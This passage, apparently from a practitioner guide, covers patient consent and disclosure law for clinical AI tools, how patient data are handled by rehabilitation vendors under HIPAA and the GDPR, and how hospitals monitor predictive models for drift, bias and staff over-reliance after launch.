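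The Medical Board of California (2026) confirms that the state's Medical Practice Act requires no specific notice of AI use, although privacy laws may apply, for example to recordings. Since 1 January 2026, a separate law has barred AI from posing as a licensed professional through titles or phrases that imply clinical authority, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*. The governor signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026)), and California laws usually take effect the following January. The July version of AB 1979 required health facilities to protect clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care (California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026)), which helps patients indirectly.

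**Texas** goes further. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell the patient. Diagnostic purposes include treatment recommendations based on the medical record, and a practitioner is anyone licensed to provide health care, including physical therapists. The requirement probably covers an infection score that guides a doctor's decision, but it may not cover an app that adjusts exercises from camera data alone.

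A second Texas law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers AI used "in relation to health care service or treatment". Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) requires the provider to disclose that the patient "is interacting with" an AI system. The disclosure is due by the date treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Patients do not interact with a score that only staff see, so the duty may not cover one. In *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, the Texas Medical Association reads the duty as limited to services in which the patient interacts with AI. The law firm Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky" and expects officials to apply it to organisations that use AI in care. The safest course in Texas is to tell patients about the AI in all three example cases.

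Patients cannot sue under the second law. The attorney general enforces it and must allow 60 days to fix a violation, after which penalties start at $10,000. A web link can satisfy the duty, provided the notice is conspicuous and in plain language. A link on a booking page might therefore comply even if a stroke has left the patient unable to read it.

**In the European Union**, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. People must be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This covers an app that talks to the patient but not a score calculated in the background. Italy also requires disclosure whenever clinicians use AI in a patient's care, so an Italian hospital has to mention the score too. Postponing the Act's high-risk rules to 2028 does not affect either duty.

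**In the United Kingdom**, the question falls mainly under the general law of consent, which the Supreme Court restated in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her doctor did not tell her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The baby was seriously injured. The court held that clinicians must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the clinician knows or should know that this particular patient would.

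The test concerns risks and alternatives rather than tools, so AI matters legally when it changes a risk or an alternative. A robot that might strain a stiff shoulder clearly does. An infection score may reveal a risk that the patient should hear about, whether a clinician or a model estimated it. Stein and colleagues argue that a clinician who overrides an AI need not tell the patient about the disagreement, because patients expect this kind of oversight. That is reasonable when the surgeon has good grounds to think the score is wrong, but it would not justify failing to mention a real danger.

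Professional rules can require more than the law does. The Physiotherapy Board of New Zealand's *AI in Physiotherapy Practice* says physiotherapists must involve patients in the decision to use any AI tool that needs their personal data, which includes most adaptive programmes.

### What a real refusal requires

Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes "front-door consent", in which patients must sign a long form that they rarely read in order to receive care at a clinic. Adding a box about AI to such a form does not give patients a choice about whether AI is used.

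Patients can refuse AI care freely only if they can get other care of similar quality in time. A patient who declines an AI clinic such as Flok Health's and then joins an 18-week queue does not have a real choice. The service could reserve some early appointments for people who decline, and check each quarter how long they waited and how well they recovered.

For adaptive therapy, the simplest alternative is often the same equipment with automatic adjustment switched off. The therapist sets how much the robot helps once a week, and the patient still gets the practice. This is a fair offer because no trial has yet isolated the benefit of automatic adjustment. The lead must therefore check before buying that the product can run with fixed settings.

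A hospital can also lose the alternative to an AI tool without noticing. In a hypothetical case from Mello's slides, nurses used to screen every patient for sepsis at the start of a shift, using a simple calculator and their own observation, until an AI tool replaced this screening. A patient who refused the AI tool would need the old screening, but after two years few nurses may remember how to do it.

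Refusing an AI tool sometimes increases the patient's risk. Stein and colleagues contrast an AI note-taker, which a doctor can replace by typing the notes, with a chatbot proven to make therapy for depression work better. A patient who declines the chatbot may recover less well, so the clinician should explain that risk and then respect the patient's decision. The same applies to a patient who would get far less practice without the robot.

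Some systems can't exclude individual patients. If software ranks every patient on a ward for the morning meeting, for example, the hospital should tell patients so plainly and not ask for consent when it couldn't honor a refusal.

### Aphasia and cognitive impairment

Someone with aphasia who can't say "robot" may still understand what a robot does. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires clinicians to presume that an adult can make a decision, and to take all practicable steps to help them do so before concluding otherwise. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a choice by any means. Other countries' laws differ in detail.

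Patients need less information than staff may expect, and they don't need to understand machine learning. Before using an adaptive robot, a patient has to understand that the machine will move their arm and change its force by itself, that it could hurt, that a button stops it, and that there is another way to exercise.

Supported communication means adapting the conversation to the patient. The therapist presents one idea at a time, writes key words in large print, and uses pictures and a card with "yes", "no" and "not sure". Showing the patient what the robot does works better than describing it, so the robot can move the therapist's own arm first. A speech and language therapist can advise on which methods suit the patient.

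Many people with aphasia mix up yes and no, so their answers need checking too. A patient who guesses has a 25% chance of getting two yes-or-no questions right, but only about a 3% chance with five. The right answer to some questions should be "no", since someone who nods at everything would otherwise pass. Asking the patient to press the stop button tests understanding without needing a verbal answer.

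Brain injury can cause the reverse problem. A man may repeat every fact correctly and agree to stop if his shoulder hurts, then carry on through the pain because he can't act on what he knows. The therapist may discover this only by watching the first session. A woman with memory loss who exercises at home may make a sound decision on Monday but forget by Thursday that the exercises change overnight. Her consent is still valid, but she can't use the safeguards it relied on, so she needs a tighter cap, a note beside the screen or someone with her.

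Clinicians shouldn't assume that patients with dementia have no interest in how AI is used in their care. In *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, a study of AI in medication reviews, one carer said that an explanation from the GP would win their trust. Others were content to trust that the NHS had tested whatever it used.

In England and Wales, if a patient lacks capacity, the power to consent belongs to an attorney whom the patient appointed for health decisions, or to a deputy whom the court has authorised. A husband or daughter doesn't gain it automatically. If there is neither an attorney nor a deputy, the clinician decides in the patient's best interests, after consulting those close to the patient about what the patient would have wanted. US states have their own rules on who may decide. Whoever decides, if the patient keeps pulling their arm away from the robot,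 the session should stop while the therapist finds out why.

Consent also goes out of date. A change within the agreed limits needs no new conversation, but one is needed when the therapist widens the range, an update lets the software change something new, or the service stops reviewing results each week. Patients may change too. Oliveira and colleagues stress that tolerance and preferences shift during palliative rehabilitation, so a programme that suited someone in March may be a burden in May. After a stroke, patients often improve. A patient whose attorney agreed to the robot in the second week may be able to decide by the sixth, and the therapist should then ask for the patient's own consent.

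### What a therapist might say

The script below is for a patient about to start a home programme for a weak arm and takes about a minute and a half to say.

| What the therapist says | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| "This programme uses AI to change your arm exercises overnight, based on your scores and your pain." | Tells the patient that AI is involved and what it does |
| "It can make them harder or easier, but only within limits I've set for you." | Explains how far the software can act alone |
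| "I check your results every Monday. Nobody checks each change before you see it." | Prevents a false belief that someone is watching |
| "The camera can miss things, so an exercise may sometimes be too hard and make your shoulder sore." | States the main risk |
| "If your pain reaches 5 out of 10, stop and ring this number." | Gives the patient a way to limit the harm |
| "Or you can do the same exercises with the automatic changes off, and I'll adjust them each week. We don't know yet which works better." | Offers a real alternative and is honest about the evidence |
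| "If you say no, you'll keep the same appointments with me." | Removes a reason to agree out of fear |
| "Can you show me what you'd do if it hurt tomorrow?" | Checks understanding |
| "Would you like to try it for two weeks, and then we'll talk again?" | Asks for a decision and sets a date to revisit it |

Mello's disclosure list also includes why the organisation believes the tool improves care and how it monitors the tool's performance, including in different patient groups. Those points fit better in a leaflet, which the family can read later. If the company wants recordings to improve its product, the therapist should ask for them separately, after the patient has decided about the exercises. For a patient with aphasia, the therapist might spread the same sentences over two visits, with a picture for each.

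## Handling the patient's data

A therapist needs to know what data a company already receives before asking a patient to share recordings with it. A privacy notice gives only part of this information, because it covers one company and the data usually pass through several.

### One patient's home programme

Suppose the man with the weak arm goes home with a tablet that films him exercising. Software estimates where his joints are in each frame. MediaPipe, a widely used program, tracks 33 points on the body. At three coordinates per point and 30 frames a second, it produces 2,970 numbers a second, or about 3.6 million in a 20-minute session. His therapist may need only about 20 numbers, such as the repetitions completed, the furthest reach and the pain score.

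Products differ in where they process the video. A movement-analysis tool from the University of Essex runs in the user's own browser and sends no images to the university. OpenCap, a Stanford system, transmits and stores video in encrypted form. Sword Health, a digital physiotherapy company, states in the European and UK version of its *Privacy Notice* that its software turns the camera feed into movement data in real time and that the company doesn't store raw images. A company can receive images without storing them, so a clinical lead should ask any vendor where the conversion happens.

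The gait-training robot that Calabrò and colleagues describe processes its camera images on the device and neither records nor transmits them, but it does send session data to a database. Nobody has yet assessed whether those data could identify a patient, who can access them, or when they are deleted.

Vendors collect more than movement data. Hinge Health, a competitor of Sword Health, uses a camera to measure joint angles, symmetry and endurance. The US version of Sword's *Privacy Notice* also lists pain, mood, medical records and the name of the patient's employer, plus sleep and glucose data if the patient connects a wearable device.

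The table follows the man's data through a typical programme. The vendor's row is based on Sword's notices.

| Where | What is there | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet | Camera feed and joint positions | Seconds, unless the software saves them |
| Vendor | Account details, exercises, pain scores, messages, movement data | Account data until he deletes the account; health records for at least the legal minimum; no stated limit for de-identified data |
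| Therapist's dashboard | Summaries, trends and alerts | Often only as long as the clinic's contract |
| Health record | The therapist's notes and any report copied into them | Set by law or policy; usually eight years after treatment ends for adults in the English NHS |
| Insurer | Enrolment, claims and any progress reports | Its own rules; ten years for Medicare Advantage plans |

The insurer's access to data is the hardest to determine. Sword may share personal data with health plans to provide the service, where the law permits it, or with the patient's consent. For example, it could confirm that the patient has enrolled or send a monthly progress report. In Europe and the UK, it may also share data with an employer "in very limited circumstances", for example to check eligibility. Someone off work with back pain may want to know this before reporting how bad the pain is.

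Patients may also assume that the vendor has explained all this. Stryker's *MotionSense Privacy Policy*, which covers a sensor system for joint replacement patients, leaves the healthcare provider to notify patients of how it uses their health information.

### Two leaks that needed no hacking

Nanz medico runs 39 ZAR rehabilitation clinics in Germany, where patients check their therapy timetable on an app. One patient noticed that the app fetched his timetable without encryption. According to heise online's *Data leak in rehab clinics*, opening the server's address in a web browser then led to other patients' names, dates of birth and medical reports, including psychotherapy notes, all without a password. One clinic alone exposed the data of more than 80,000 patients. After the patient reported the problem, he could use the same gap to read the note staff had just made about his call.

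The company closed the gap quickly and said it had found no sign of a leak or tampering. But heise online points out that at least one outsider had read the data.

A similar failure affected Confidant Health, a US service that uses AI in treating mental illness and addiction. Bîzgă (2024), in *Confidant Health Data Breach*, reports that a security researcher found 126,276 of its files in an online database with no password. In both cases the weak point was a server that patients never saw. A lead should therefore ask for an outside security test of the vendor's servers as well as its app.

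### A complication model's data

A complication model uses data that staff have already entered, so it needs no camera. If the model runs inside the hospital's own system, the data can stay in the building. If it runs on the vendor's servers, a copy of the data leaves the hospital, and the vendor may keep the inputs and scores in logs to investigate errors.

Each score is also new information about the patient, and some models produce dozens during one stay. A readmission risk of 40% may stay in the record long after the danger has passed, and an insurer that requests the notes may see it. The hospital can keep routine scores in a separate log with its own deletion date, and copy a score into the notes only when a clinician acts on it. The hospital has to keep the log long enough to compare predictions with outcomes.

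### Why removing names may not be enough

In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Nair and colleagues (2023) trained a model on five minutes of movement from each of 55,541 players of a virtual-reality game. The model then identified players correctly 94% of the time from another 100 seconds of movement, and 73% of the time from 10 seconds. In an earlier experiment, Miller and colleagues (2020) identified 95% of 511 people from their movements while they watched and rated 360-degree videos.

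The researchers already had a labelled sample of each person's movement to compare with, and the players were all doing the same task, so these results don't mean that a stranger could name a patient from a file of joint angles. A stroke patient's movement also changes as the arm recovers, which should make matching harder over several months. But a rehabilitation company has labelled samples of every patient with an account, and a games company that buys the "anonymous" recordings might have them too.

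Other details can identify people more easily. A 91-year-old who broke a leg in a small town in May may be the only such patient there. Companies can also match people without exchanging names. Sword's European notice allows the company to send Meta hashed email addresses, where the law permits. Hashing turns an address into a code, but the same address always gives the same code, so Meta can compare the codes with those of its own users.

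The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), offers two ways to de-identify data. A company can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints. Or an expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The list doesn't mention gait, so a company might remove the names from full joint recordings and treat them as de-identified. The expert route is safer for data this detailed. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still treats coded records as personal data when someone holding them could reasonably trace the patient.

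The most dependable way to protect a patient's data is to keep less of it. Twenty summary numbers per session reveal far less than 3.6 million coordinates. But nobody can check from the summaries whether the patient was leaning, so a service might keep full recordings for a few weeks and then only the summaries.

### Using data for care

HIPAA lets US providers use and share patient data for treatment, payment and healthcare operations without the patient's written permission. Treatment includes a therapist reading the dashboard, and operations include a hospital checking its complication model against its own patients. Much of what goes to an insurer counts as payment, but the provider must send only the minimum necessary. A patient who pays the full cost of a service out of pocket can require the provider not to tell the insurer about it.

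A vendor that handles these data for a hospital must sign a business associate agreement. The agreement limits what the vendor may do with the data and requires it to report breaches and, if feasible, to return or destroy the data when the contract ends.

The GDPR gives health data extra protection, so an organisation that uses them needs a condition from Article 9 as well as a legal basis from Article 6. Article 9(2)(h) covers the provision of care, so a hospital usually doesn't need consent to use data for treatment, although it does need consent to the treatment itself. Sword relies on this condition for its therapy. For improving its services and for product innovation, it lists "legitimate interests", which is an Article 6 basis. That basis is not enough by itself for health data, so a lead should ask which Article 9 condition Sword relies on for those uses.

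The notice also names Sword as the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A hospital can give binding instructions to a vendor that only processes data on its behalf, but not to another controller. The lead should settle which role the vendor has before the first patient signs up.

Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Adding two repetitions to an exercise is unlikely to count, but discharging a patient or refusing to pay for rehabilitation probably would. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers, describes the rule as a general ban with exceptions such as explicit consent. These decisions can use health data only if the patient has given explicit consent or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The UK loosened its version of the rule in the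 Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept strict limits on decisions that use health data.

Having a person sign off on an automated decision may not take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An insurer whose reviewers nearly always follow a recovery forecast could face the same argument.

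### Research, product improvement and model training

Secondary use means using a patient's data for a purpose other than that patient's care. The rules depend on who benefits and on whether the aim is to produce generalizable knowledge.

| Use | United States, under HIPAA | European Union, under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital checks a model on its own patients | Operations; no written permission | Usually the condition that covers running health services |
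| Researchers plan a study for publication | Written permission, a waiver from a review board, or data with identifiers removed | Explicit consent, or a research condition in EU or national law with safeguards |
| A vendor trains a product for other customers | Written permission, or de-identified data if the hospital's contract allows it | The vendor needs its own legal basis and an Article 9 condition |

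Research that uses identifiable records normally needs ethics review. A US review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. European countries have their own review rules. The line between research and quality improvement is unclear, so a hospital that may want to publish its silent trial should consult the ethics committee before the trial starts.

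HIPAA no longer applies to patient data once a vendor has de-identified it. Sword reserves the right to use de-identified information for any lawful purpose and to share it with unaffiliated companies. But a vendor acting as a hospital's business associate may de-identify the hospital's data for its own use only if their agreement permits it, so the hospital can refuse or set conditions.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will create another route. From March 2029, researchers and companies can apply to a public body for access to most kinds of health data, including data from medical devices and wellness apps. Permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms. Applicants will work inside a secure system and take out only anonymous results. The regulation forbids using the data to exclude someone from insurance.

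Patients will be able to opt out at any time without giving a reason, though countries may make exceptions for some public-interest work. An opt-out won't affect permits that the public body has already issued. It applies only to this route, so a patient must object separately to a vendor's own reuse of the data.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the plan would recognise AI development as a possible legitimate interest, with an unconditional right to object. The Commission also wanted to ease the rules on automated decisions and widen the definition of scientific research. A Council draft from early 2026 appeared to drop both changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

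The EU member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they would keep the present definition of personal data but allow AI to be trained on sensitive data, with new safeguards. The campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI*. Negotiations on a final text can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, and Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* describes a pause there after a split in the largest party group, so the existing GDPR still applies in December 2026.

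### Apps outside HIPAA

HIPAA covers healthcare providers, health plans and the companies that work for them. Data from an exercise app fall under HIPAA if a US hospital supplies the app, but usually not if the patient downloads the same app from an app store.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against such companies for deceiving customers. In July 2026 the FTC, Utah and California sued Hims & Hers, which sells prescription medicines online. They allege that it shared customers' health information with Meta, Snap and others after promising to keep it private. The company calls the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*), and no court has ruled on them. Five more states joined the case in November (FTC, 2026).

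A separate federal rule requires health apps to tell users about breaches, and the FTC's 2024 update to it remains in force. The agency's *Rescission of Policy Statement* withdrew an older statement on the subject as out of date. Venable's *FTC and States Take Action Against Hims & Hers* (2026) notes that the FTC did not use the breach rule against Hims & Hers, but had used it in similar cases under the previous administration. Federal protection therefore depends heavily on what an app has promised, and a company that promises little is harder to accuse of deception.

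State laws fill some of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent for many uses of health data and lets individuals sue. Benesch's *Emerging Enforcement Trends in Digital Health Data Privacy* (2026) reports that Nevada has a similar law, Connecticut has adopted parts of it, and New York was still considering its own version in August 2026. Sword Health's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Notice* says that in Connecticut the company will obtain opt-in consent before processing consumer health data.

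Benesch also describes a patient's lawsuit against UCHealth, a Colorado hospital system, filed in August 2026. The patient alleges that a Meta tracking pixel, a piece of code on the hospital's website, sent people's searches for doctors and symptoms to Meta. A clinic that sends patients to a vendor's sign-up page should check that page for trackers, because just visiting a page about stroke rehabilitation may reveal a diagnosis.

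### How widely should companies and researchers reuse data?

Wider reuse of patient data could produce better and fairer models. The Dutch bowel surgery model described earlier, for example, had too few underweight patients to learn from. *Towards a Closed-Loop Bioengineering Framework for Immersive VR-Based Telerehabilitation Integrating Wearable Biosensing* (Roccaforte, Sinardi and colleagues, 2026) warns that rehabilitation models often learn from small, unbalanced groups. It calls for training data to include failed attempts and interrupted sessions, because software trained only on successful ones may suit fitter and more confident patients.

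Asking everyone for consent can make the imbalance worse. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 stroke patients have aphasia. If 60% of the others agree to share their data but only 20% of those with aphasia do, the training set contains 5,400 patients without aphasia and 200 with it, so the share with aphasia falls from 10% to under 4%. An opt-out system would probably lose fewer of them. But they may have agreed less often because they couldn't read the form, which a hospital can correct with a better form and more time.

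The case against broad reuse is that patients lose control over how their data are used. Someone might willingly contribute data to a falls model but object to helping an insurer shorten other people's stays, as patients in the database behind nH Predict may unknowingly have done. Purposes can also widen over time. Sword's European notice includes using personal data to identify people who might benefit from its prediction products and to "drive enrollment". EDRi (2026) argues that the Commission's wider definition of research would have let companies develop commercial AI under exemptions meant for public-interest science.

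These arguments concern different uses of data, so a single rule would be a mistake. A hospital should be able to test a model's safety on data from all its patients, because leaving some out could hide harm to them. Public-interest research can reasonably use an opt-out with ethics review. It seems fairer to ask patients before using their detailed movement recordings for commercial training. Nobody should use data collected for a patient's therapy to limit that patient's coverage without their explicit agreement.

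### What withdrawal can achieve

A patient who withdraws consent can stop further collection and keep their data out of future training. Under the GDPR, withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful, and Sword says the same in its notice. The patient can also ask for erasure, but medical records are often exempt. Hinge Health tells US patients on its *Privacy Request* page that it may have to keep information protected by HIPAA. If the vendor has already removed the names and merged the files, it may be unable to find the patient's data.

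Removing a patient from a trained model is harder than deleting their recordings, because training has already adjusted the model's internal numbers and deletion leaves those unchanged. The developer can retrain without that patient, but this is expensive for a large model and will barely change it if the patient was one of 10,000. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes planning for withdrawals in advance. A developer might split 10,000 patients into 20 groups of 500, train a small model on each group and combine their answers. When one patient withdraws, the developer retrains only that group's model, using the remaining 499 patients. The combined answers may be less accurate, since each small model learns from fewer patients.

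Regulators can have a model deleted when a company has broken the law. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app developer Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos, after alleging that it had misled those users. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in 2024 that authorities may order the erasure of a model trained on unlawfully processed data. These powers don't help a patient who agreed to lawful training and later changed their mind.

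A therapist can therefore promise only something like, "If you change your mind, the company will delete your recordings and leave your data out of the next version of the model, but it can't take your data out of the version it has already trained." The therapist should tell the patient this before the patient agrees.

### Questions to settle in a vendor contract

The answers below suit a hospital that supplies a home programme. They are a starting point for its lawyers.

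| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| What leaves the patient's device? | A written list of data; no video without separate permission |
| Who decides how to use the data? | The hospital; the vendor follows its instructions |
| May the vendor de-identify data or train models with them? | Only for named purposes, with an expert check for movement recordings |
| What if the vendor passes de-identified data on? | Every recipient must agree not to re-identify anyone |
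| What do insurers and employers receive? | Named items only, and nothing for coverage decisions without the patient's written agreement |
| Do the app or sign-up pages contain advertising trackers? | No |
| How long does the vendor keep each kind of data? | A date for each, including logs and backups |
| What happens when a patient withdraws? | Collection stops that day, deletion follows within 30 days where the law allows, and the next training run leaves the patient out |
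| Who tests security, and how fast does the vendor report a breach? | An outside tester every year; a report within 24 hours, since EU hospitals normally have 72 hours to tell the regulator |
| What happens if the contract ends or someone buys the vendor? | The hospital gets its records in a usable format, the vendor confirms deletion in writing, and any buyer is bound by the same terms |

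## Monitoring the system after it goes live

Once staff are using the system, the clinical lead has to keep checking that it works. The local test covered past patients and perhaps a few months of current ones. Surgeons, laboratories and vendors change what they do afterwards, often without telling the people who rely on the model.

### What to record from the first day

Recording has to start at launch, because nobody can tell that alerts have halved without knowing how many there used to be.

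| Record | Infection model | Home exercise programme |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with times | Blood marker of inflammation 48 mg/L, entered 07:25 | Success rate 90%, pain 2 out of 10 |
| Model version | 4.2 | 7.1, with the therapist's limits of 3 March |
| Output | Risk 12%; alert sent 07:30 | Raise the reach from 50 cm to 52 cm |
| Clinician's decision | Examined the wound at 09:15 | Kept the reach at 50 cm |
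| Reason | "Lower end of wound red and warm" | "Shoulder sore the next morning" |
| Outcome | Infection confirmed on day 6 | Unassisted reach of 46 cm in week 4 |

The log must include patients the model did not flag, because the missed cases are among them. A log of alerts alone is enough to calculate the model's positive predictive value but not its sensitivity.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises organisations to know which version of a tool was in use at any time and to document their reasons for both following and overriding its advice. Liu and Liu want records in proportion to the risk. For an exercise app, a one-line entry for each nightly change is probably enough. A robot should also save the force and arm position from the seconds before any emergency stop, because nobody will be able to work out why it pulled without them.

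NHS Resolution warns that harm from an AI device may take several years to become clear. A hospital should therefore keep the short entries in the table for as long as a patient could bring a claim, even if it deletes video within weeks.

### How drift appears in the record

Drift is a change in patients, care or data after deployment that alters a model's performance. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, lists seasonal illness, staff turnover and new devices among the causes. Some changes show up in the log within a day, while others take months.

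A changed laboratory code is the easiest problem to spot. Suppose the laboratory gives a blood test a new code and the model can no longer find the results. The share of patients with no value for that test jumps from 3% to 100% on a single date. Many models fill a gap with a typical value, so every patient still gets a plausible score, but the sickest patients' scores fall and the model sends fewer alerts.

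A new surgical protocol is harder to recognise. If surgeons start sending knee replacement patients home the same day, only those patients will lack blood tests from the second day. Family doctors will then treat some of the infections, which the hospital will never record. The model will appear to predict too many infections, although patients may be getting just as many as before.

A vendor update can change the scores even when the inputs stay the same. To catch this, the lead can keep 100 past cases and run them through each new version before it goes live. If a patient's complication risk moves from 8% to 15% on identical data, the vendor has to explain why, and the hospital may need a new alert threshold. In an exercise programme, an update might raise the target success rate from 70% to 80%. Patients would then get easier exercises and higher scores, which a therapist could mistake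 for recovery.

The remedy depends on the cause. Staff can repair a broken data feed the same day, but a lasting change in patients or care may require recalibrating the model and testing it locally again.

### Six infections a quarter

Accuracy is hard to monitor in a small unit. With 300 patients a quarter and an infection rate of 2%, a unit would expect 6 infections. Even if the rate stays the same, the count will range from 2 to 11 in about 96% of quarters, so a rise from 3 infections to 9 could be due to chance alone. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the count would exceed 11 in only about half of quarters.

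The model's sensitivity is even harder to track. In a quarter with six infections, a model that finds 80% of cases will find three or fewer about 10% of the time. If its sensitivity drops to 60%, it will find three or fewer about 46% of the time, so even a serious decline will often go unnoticed for a quarter or two.

Pooling data across units makes a real rise in infections easier to detect. Ten similar units would average 60 infections a quarter in total, and that total would usually vary between 45 and 75 by chance, so a rise to 90 would stand out. However, pooling can hide a fault that affects only one unit, such as the one with the laboratory code.

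Each unit should also watch measures that don't depend on infections. The example infection model from earlier sections flags 11.4% of patients, or about 34 in 300, and that number would usually vary between 23 and 45 by chance. If it fell to 15, the lead would have good reason to investigate immediately. Changes in missing inputs or the average predicted risk can also reveal a problem early. None of these measures shows that the model is accurate, but the lead can use a sudden change in one of them to decide where to look for a problem.

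### When treatment spoils the accuracy check

As the section on hidden errors explained, a model can look less accurate because staff acted on it successfully. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of doctors who prevent the low blood pressure that a sepsis model predicted. The infection example shows how large the effect can be. Of 1,000 patients, 20 would get an infection, and the model flagged 16 of them. Suppose staff act on the alerts and prevent half of those 16 infections.

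| | No action on alerts | Action prevents 8 infections |
|---|---|---|
| Infections among the 114 flagged patients | 16 | 8 |
| Infections among the 886 others | 4 | 4 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 7% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

Total infections fall from 20 to 12, but both accuracy measures get worse. According to *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, this bias grows as a model improves outcomes more, which makes real deterioration in the model harder to detect.

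One remedy is to hide the output for a random group of patients and measure accuracy in them. This gives an unbiased estimate, but it becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts. It also needs a large hospital, because a unit with 1,200 patients a year that hid the scores of 10% of them would see only two or three infections a year in that group.

Another way to monitor the system is to track patients' outcomes instead of the model's accuracy. However, better cleaning or a new antibiotic could reduce infections even while the model was failing.

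The third remedy is causal inference, which estimates what would have happened without the treatment. Analysts might compare patients who received early treatment with equally ill patients who had similar scores but did not receive it. The reliability of the comparison depends on how well doctors recorded why they treated one patient and not another.

A simpler step works for alerts that detect an existing problem. The person who responds records what they find, such as pus in the wound, before treating it. The case then counts as a correct alert even if the patient recovers quickly.

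### Reading override rates

The percentage of recommendations that therapists reject isn't enough to judge how well a programme is working. If they reject only 2%, the programme may be very good, or they may be accepting its advice unread. If they reject 90%, either the programme is poor or they distrust it. The lead has to look at individual cases to find out which explanation is right.

Two therapists could review 30 cases in which the software's recommendation was rejected, without seeing the recommendation or the original decision. If they make the same choice as the treating therapist in 27 cases, the software needs fixing. If they choose what the software recommended in 27, the staff need to see evidence that it works. The same check on a sample of accepted recommendations shows whether staff are approving mistakes. Recording how long staff take to accept a plan also helps, because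 someone who accepts it after three seconds can't have watched a one-minute video.

Differences in rejection rates between people and tasks are often more informative than the overall rate. If every therapist rejects the same shoulder exercise, the rule for that exercise is probably wrong. If one therapist rejects 60% of the system's recommendations and the others reject 8%, the lead should ask what that therapist has noticed before assuming stubbornness. A rejection rate that falls gradually from 20% to 2% over six months, without a software update, suggests that people have stopped checking the recommendations.

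Doctors can dismiss most alerts and still be reviewing them properly. When only 14% of flagged patients have an infection, a doctor who examines every one of them carefully will dismiss 86% of the alerts. The log should distinguish "examined, no infection" from "closed without seeing the patient", because only the second suggests a problem.

### How many hospitals check

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The survey asked those hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated with their own data.

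| Local check | Any models | All or most models | All or most, independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 41% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 31% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 38% |

Hospitals in a larger group did much better than independent ones, at 76% for accuracy and 62% for each of the other two. Small independent hospitals have fewer analysts and patients, so they are the most likely to need help from a partner.

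The trend is upward but easy to exaggerate. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias in 2023. These figures are close to Chang and colleagues' 63% and 44% for hospitals that had checked all or most of their models that year, so the fair comparison for accuracy is with 71%, not 82%.

Even these numbers probably overstate how much checking hospitals do. About half of hospitals responded, usually through their head of information technology, and the survey did not measure how good the checks were or whether anyone acted on them. Between 15% and 21% answered "don't know", depending on the check. The survey also covered only acute hospitals, so rehabilitation hospitals may do better or worse.

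### Loss of clinical skill

Therapists who let software progress every exercise may become worse at doing it themselves. *Ontological deskilling* describes the usual explanation, that clinicians who delegate a task get less practice and correction, and gradually move from doing the work to supervising it.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations done without AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The review found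 no other direct evidence of lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the last rate was no better than the first.

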